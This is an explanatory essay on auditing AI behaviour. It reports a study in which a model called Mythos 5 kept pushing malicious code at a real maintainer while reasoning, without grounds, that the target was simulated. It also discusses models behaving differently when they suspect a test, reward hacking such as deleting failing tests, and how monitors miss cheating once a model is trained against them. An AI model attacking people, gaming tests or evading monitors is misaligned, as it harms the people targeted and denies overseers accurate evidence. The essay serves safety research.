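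Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the worst run for the institute by editing its compaction summary. They stopped the transcript as Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 statements that suggested or said outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With each edited summary, they either had the model resume the task using simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

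Once about four statements had been added, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 added, it still continued the attack in all 25 samples. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Because it continued in every sample without that section, the upper and lower limits on the probability of necessity are equal, and the measured rates imply that the section would have prevented 88% of the attacks. With so few samples, the true rate of continuing despite the section could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

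This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line cut the original route to 0%, but the edits differed in ways that probably matter. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan, and followed the model for a few turns. The institute put its statements in a summary of earlier work, when the model was already carrying out its plan, and gave it 50 turns to continue. The reminders that wore off within three turns also suggest that position matters. A claim that Mythos 5 "stops when it knows the target is real" would therefore need to specify how and when the model learns this.

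The gap between answers and actions also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked under conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over to direct questions better than to long tasks. A simpler possibility is that the question makes the model consider something it would otherwise have ignored. Models explicitly reasoned about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Either way, a model's answer to an investigator's question is poor evidence of what guided it while it was working.

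Both organisations conclude that Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards whatever let it continue. Anthropic had called this biased reasoning in September, and the institute calls it motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers also keep one. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

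Every invalid argument favoured a simulation, which the institute takes as a sign of motive. We should expect some of that asymmetry even without a motive, because the maintainer was real and arguments for true conclusions are more likely to be valid. A fairer test would include cases where the target is simulated and the model can finish its task only by concluding that the target is real. If the model then argued equally badly that the target was real, the case for a motive would be much stronger.

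The institute suspects that training favours convenient conclusions when they help a model complete tasks, but calls its evidence relatively indirect because it had no detailed information about the training. Anthropic had that information, but the rates it measured did not rise during reinforcement learning. The institute could still be right if training produced the habit early or in a form that Anthropic's classifier missed, but neither organisation has shown this.

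Anthropic and the institute differ more clearly over why the newer models behaved better. In 100 simulated exercises, the institute found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. In September, Anthropic had hypothesised that such improvements came from better training environments, and the retraining experiment gave this some support. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also reports that the two organisations disagree on whether training or awareness of being evaluated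 explains the better behaviour.

A model's suspicions about its situation complicate the comparison. It may be more likely to attack if it thinks the targets are fake, and less likely if it thinks somebody is testing its conduct. In Anthropic's own replication, severely harmful actions fell from 82% of runs for Mythos 5 to 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was.

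Comparing models can't separate the effects of training from those of test awareness, because both changed between releases. Separating them would require changing a single model's awareness of the test and nothing else. Anthropic attempted this in earlier steering experiments on other models, but those experiments didn't establish whether the steering vectors changed only that awareness.

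## What each kind of evidence justifies in a safety audit

Anthropic's investigators never found a definitive root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, and an ordinary safety audit allows less time than they had. But auditors can make many of their decisions without knowing the root cause.

The table lists six claims an audit might make and the minimum evidence that would justify each. The sample wordings are mostly about the coding agent, and their figures are invented.

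| Claim | Minimum evidence | Wording an auditor may use | Decision it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This part is associated with the behaviour | A measure that predicts the behaviour in new runs | "This head is more active in runs that end in a deletion." | Triage; monitoring, if the accuracy holds in current use | Whether the model uses the part |
| Changing it changes the rate on tested cases | An intervention with a matched control, on new prompts, with a margin of error | "Replacing the sentence cut deletions from 40% to 10% on these 50 tasks." | Choosing what to repair | Other tasks, other causes and any single run |
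| This run would have gone otherwise | A rerun with the original random numbers and surroundings, or limits from many restarts of this run | "When we restarted this run without the sentence, deletions fell from 95% to 5%, so the sentence was probably necessary here." | Incident finding | Whether the same holds in other runs |
| The cause is a named concept | Swaps that change only that concept and have the predicted effects, plus tests of rival names | "In these tasks, the direction acts as a 'deadline' variable and doesn't respond to other kinds of pressure." | Incident finding that gives a reason; repair aimed at the concept | Concepts that always varied together in the tests |
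| The fix removes the cause | The original cause no longer has an effect, on new tasks and in new wordings | "After retraining, the deadline made no measurable difference on 200 new tasks." | Repair | Other causes of the same behaviour |
| No such cause is present | A search that covers the conditions of use and has a known success rate on planted causes | "The search found 9 of 10 planted causes of this kind, and none in this model." | Release, alongside other safeguards | Kinds of cause that nobody planted |

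Triage needs the least evidence because a mistake only means more testing. Suppose the agent's prompt has 200 sentences and testing each one takes 100 runs, so testing them all takes 20,000. If the 20 sentences with the highest attribution scores include the cause 70% of the time, an auditor can test those first in 2,000 runs and test the rest only if the cause isn't among them. The same scores would be a poor reason to tell a customer that one of those sentences caused an incident.

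Naming a cause requires particular care. Researchers often label a sparse autoencoder latent by having a language model describe the texts that activate it, and then test whether the description predicts which new texts will activate it. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good score on this test doesn't confirm that the latent has any causal role. They also cite work by Thomas Heap and colleagues in which such descriptions scored well even for networks with random weights.

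A repair can succeed without removing the cause. Suppose a developer tries two fixes for the coding agent:

| Deletion rate | With "This ships tonight" | With a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 40% | 10% |
| Filter that blocks nine deletions in ten | 4% | 1% |
| Retraining that removes the response to deadlines | 10% | 10% |

Only the retraining removes the cause, because the sentence still quadruples the deletion rate when the filter is on. But the filter leaves fewer deletions in both columns, so a developer who mainly wants to protect users' tests should prefer it. Removing the cause matters if someone later runs the same model without the filter.

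A fall in detected misbehaviour is weaker evidence of a repair than it looks, because the model may have learned to misbehave in ways that the detector misses. A better test is whether the repair also reduces misbehaviour that the detector misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a designated set of parameters during training, then remove those parameters. In their experiments, which used only small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent cheating that the monitors couldn't detect.

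### Finding a problem without explaining it

To test how well auditing works, researchers plant a problem in a model and see whether other people can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to pursue a hidden objective, and researchers who didn't know the objective tried to work out what it was. The organisers could tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounded plausible because they knew the answer, which nobody does in a real audit.

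*AuditBench* (2026) extends this design to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator talks to a model over several turns and tries to identify the behaviour, with a different set of tools in each condition. Some tools only change how the investigator prompts or samples the model, for example by prefilling the start of its answer. Others, such as sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, read or alter its activations. The investigators succeeded most often with a third kind of tool, which uses a second language model to write many varied inputs for the prompting techniques.

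The most successful tools in this comparison didn't use the model's internals. This makes sense when searching for a hidden behaviour, because trying more situations gives it more chances to appear. The same tools may not be the best at explaining the behaviour once someone has found it.

An auditor can find a real problem by following a false explanation. Suppose a tool that turns activations into text produces the phrase "afraid of being shut down" for the coding agent. The auditor sets up tasks in which failure leads to shutdown, and the agent deletes the failing tests. Further runs show that it deletes them just as often when nobody mentions shutdown. The explanation was wrong, but the auditor has found an agent that deletes tests, which anyone can confirm by running it. Training the agent not to fear shutdown would probably not stop it from deleting tests.

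The auditor should confirm the problem without the tool that revealed it, especially if the tool changes the model. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being evaluated, the misaligned actions came from a model with altered activations. They were a good reason to look for the same behavior in more realistic tests, but they didn't establish that the unaltered model would act that way in use. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly checked the activation readings against prompt variations and other interpretability methods.

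### Why absence is the hardest claim

One reproducible case shows that a problem exists, but a failure to find one may only reflect a poor search. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and nobody can tell them apart without a magnet. Similarly, an audit can rule out only the causes that its tests would have revealed.

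Even a simple claim about how often a model misbehaves takes many runs to support. If the coding agent deletes no tests in 300 runs, its true deletion rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 10,000 uses a day, that would mean up to 100 deletions. This calculation assumes that the 300 runs resemble ordinary use. If the agent deletes tests only under a condition that the auditor never creates, more runs of the same kind will not reveal this.

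Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. In a later scan of about 481 million transcripts, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents is a useful check on the method, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

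Hidden motives are harder still, because current tools often miss them. In the benchmark described earlier, AI auditors using a natural language autoencoder, without access to the training data, uncovered the motive in at most 15% of attempts. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has such a motive, and that audits never report a motive that isn't there. If one audit with a 15% success rate finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6%. With a 90% success rate, it would fall to 1.1%. This is why the last row of the table lists a known success rate as a requirement.

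However, the success rate comes from motives that researchers planted, and real ones may be harder to find. A motive that arises over long training might leave fewer traces than a planted one, or it might appear only in unusual situations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much broader claim of absence. It argues that unknown severe pervasive misalignment, meaning serious bad tendencies that show up across many situations without the company's knowledge, is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It draws on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how the company trained the covered models, and its alignment assessment of them. Each line supports a verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

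The combined verdict is stronger than any single line of evidence would justify, which is reasonable if the lines are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start even and each line of evidence alone would divide them by three. Four independent lines reduce the probability to about 1%. If all four depend on the same assumption, they count for little more than one line, and the probability falls only to about 25%. One such assumption might be that models don't recognise tests. In the report's limitations, Anthropic says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

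For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, rather than that the misalignment is unlikely. This caution seems right, because a test can reveal such misalignment only if it happens to recreate the context.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level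 of risk.

A reader can accept the conclusion and reject much of the argument for it, because "this model could not cause a catastrophe" and "this model has no hidden bad tendencies" are different claims. Establishing the first doesn't require explaining the model's behaviour, but it goes out of date sooner because the next model may be more capable. The *Risk Report* warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

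METR's agreement is evidence about Anthropic's reasoning more than about its models. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during that process. Examples that do not appear in the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report could have overestimated it.

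Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" such claims is premature. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Companies also rarely state their claims in a standard form that others could check. A claim such as "we found 9 of 10 planted causes" at least lets an outsider repeat the search and dispute the number.

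### How often the wording is too strong

In their survey, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. They compared the level of Pearl's scheme that each method reached with the level that the claim's wording implied. Few papers name an estimand, so they assigned common verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates", to levels.

In typical cases, papers reported probing results as if the model used the information, or used patching results to call a set of components "the circuit" for a behaviour. Other papers generalised from a single set of prompts.

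The figure of one half is not an error rate. It comes from a survey that Joshi and colleagues call a pilot study, and it depends on how they classified the verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual, but many researchers use it to mean that a probe can read the information. The primary annotator, a model, was less confident on average about claims that were two levels too strong (4.0) than about claims without a gap (4.9). Large gaps may be harder to judge, but Joshi and colleagues say the pattern may be peculiar to that model, because agreement between annotators about confidence was close to chance.

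The ambiguity of "encodes" is more dangerous in an audit than in a research paper. A specialist who reads that a head "encodes urgency" may know to look up the experiment, but a manager might approve a repair that disables the head. "A probe can predict the deadline from this head's output" is slightly longer but less likely to lead to that decision.

### Whether success on practical tasks is enough

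Some researchers would judge interpretability less by its explanations than by what people can do with them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. They now measure progress by performance on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for a goal that nobody can study directly. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, a proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

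Their main argument comes from their own experience. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected probes built on sparse autoencoder latents to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false.

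Nanda and colleagues also think useful work rarely needs a full explanation. Their leading example is the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the researchers partly corrected for the model's awareness of tests even though they understood little of what was happening inside it. Nanda and colleagues recommend first trying simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's reasoning, and adding complexity only when these fail.

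Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Suppose a probe flags every dishonest run in a benchmark where all the cheating involves editing test files. The probe might be responding to dishonesty or only to the edits, and a perfect score is consistent with both. If it responds only to the edits, it would miss an agent that cheats by writing the expected answers into the program.

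Both sides cite the disappointing results of probes built on sparse autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues think these results show the value of practical tests, which exposed a weakness that wasn't visible in the reconstruction scores. Joshi and colleagues think the problems on new data were predictable because no one had established what the probes had learned.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Nanda and colleagues warn that people can overfit to a proxy task, for example by building a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". They advise researchers to keep asking how the proxy could differ from the real goal and to test on different data. For the dishonesty probe, that means testing it on honest runs that edit test files and dishonest runs that don't. Auditors would use the same tests to rule out the rival explanation.

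They differ over how to handle rival explanations that nobody has thought of. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which the data could support only one explanation, so that users know what to check before relying on the result. This would be especially valuable for a release decision, because a developer can't test in advance every situation a model will meet. But they concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally hard to obtain, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts failures in advance. For now, auditors have to rely mostly on practical tests, but they can follow Joshi and colleagues in recording which rival explanations those tests have excluded.

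### Probes that detect reward hacking

Monitoring is the strongest case for accepting evidence that predicts misbehavior without establishing its cause. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studied three open-source models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. These figures cover much more than flagrant cheating. The paper's examples include models that reason about hidden tests and models that copy solutions from memory when told to solve the problem themselves.

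The researchers compared average activations on simple artificial code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking, then built probes to detect it. According to Goodfire, the probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's reasoning, and work well beyond their training data. A probe also uses far less compute than having a second language model read every transcript.

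The title's claim that models "know" is stronger than monitoring requires. To support it, the researchers looked for internet texts that activate the direction most strongly. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary work, and another was about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These texts are good evidence that the direction is related to gaming a measure, but they don't show that the model uses the direction when it decides to cheat. The signal could be a by-product of that decision.

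If the goal is only to pause suspicious runs and have a person check them, a probe that detects a by-product of hacking is enough. Its usefulness depends on how many hacks it catches and how many of its alarms are false. Goodfire also suggests using the alarms to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage hacking, which a person can inspect without knowing how the model represents cheating.

Prediction is no longer enough when circumstances change, most simply when the behaviour becomes more or less common. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If half of all runs contain hacks, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% do, about 15% are correct, even though the probe's error rates haven't changed. A developer who moves the probe from a training run full of hacks to ordinary use might therefore need a different threshold or many more reviewers.

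The probe's accuracy can also change, because a by-product may stop accompanying the behaviour in a new model or on a new kind of task. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) reports an encouraging result for a monitor that summarises how a coding model's activations move over time. Qu prepared the monitor using an early version of the model and no model-generated examples of hacking. After reinforcement learning had made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor still detected and located it. The result covers only one coding model, but auditors should ask for this kind of test before trusting an old probe on a new version.

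The risk is greater when a developer trains the model against the monitor. Hu and colleagues explain that if a monitor's verdicts affect the reward, training can favour cheating that the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may miss cheating later. Discarding flagged runs carries a similar risk because undetected hacks still earn rewards. Qu also used the monitor's representation to guide training, and reports less hacking and more correct answers. An auditor trying to confirm such a result in another model would want a detector that was not used to train that model.

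Showing that the signal predicts hacking is also not enough to justify using it to change the model's behaviour. Someone who wants to prevent hacking by subtracting the direction must show that doing so lowers the hacking rate and leaves honest work intact. Qu tested steering this way and found that it suppressed hacking while retaining successful honest answers.

Anthropic's interpretability team is now pursuing both monitoring and causal explanation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes the team's shift from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another reason is that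 the recent incidents have created a need to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour and explain them to the public.

Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of its situation drove the decision. Auditors can already answer many questions about the situation by editing the transcript. A claim about what the model was thinking names a concept, so it needs the stronger evidence listed in the table.
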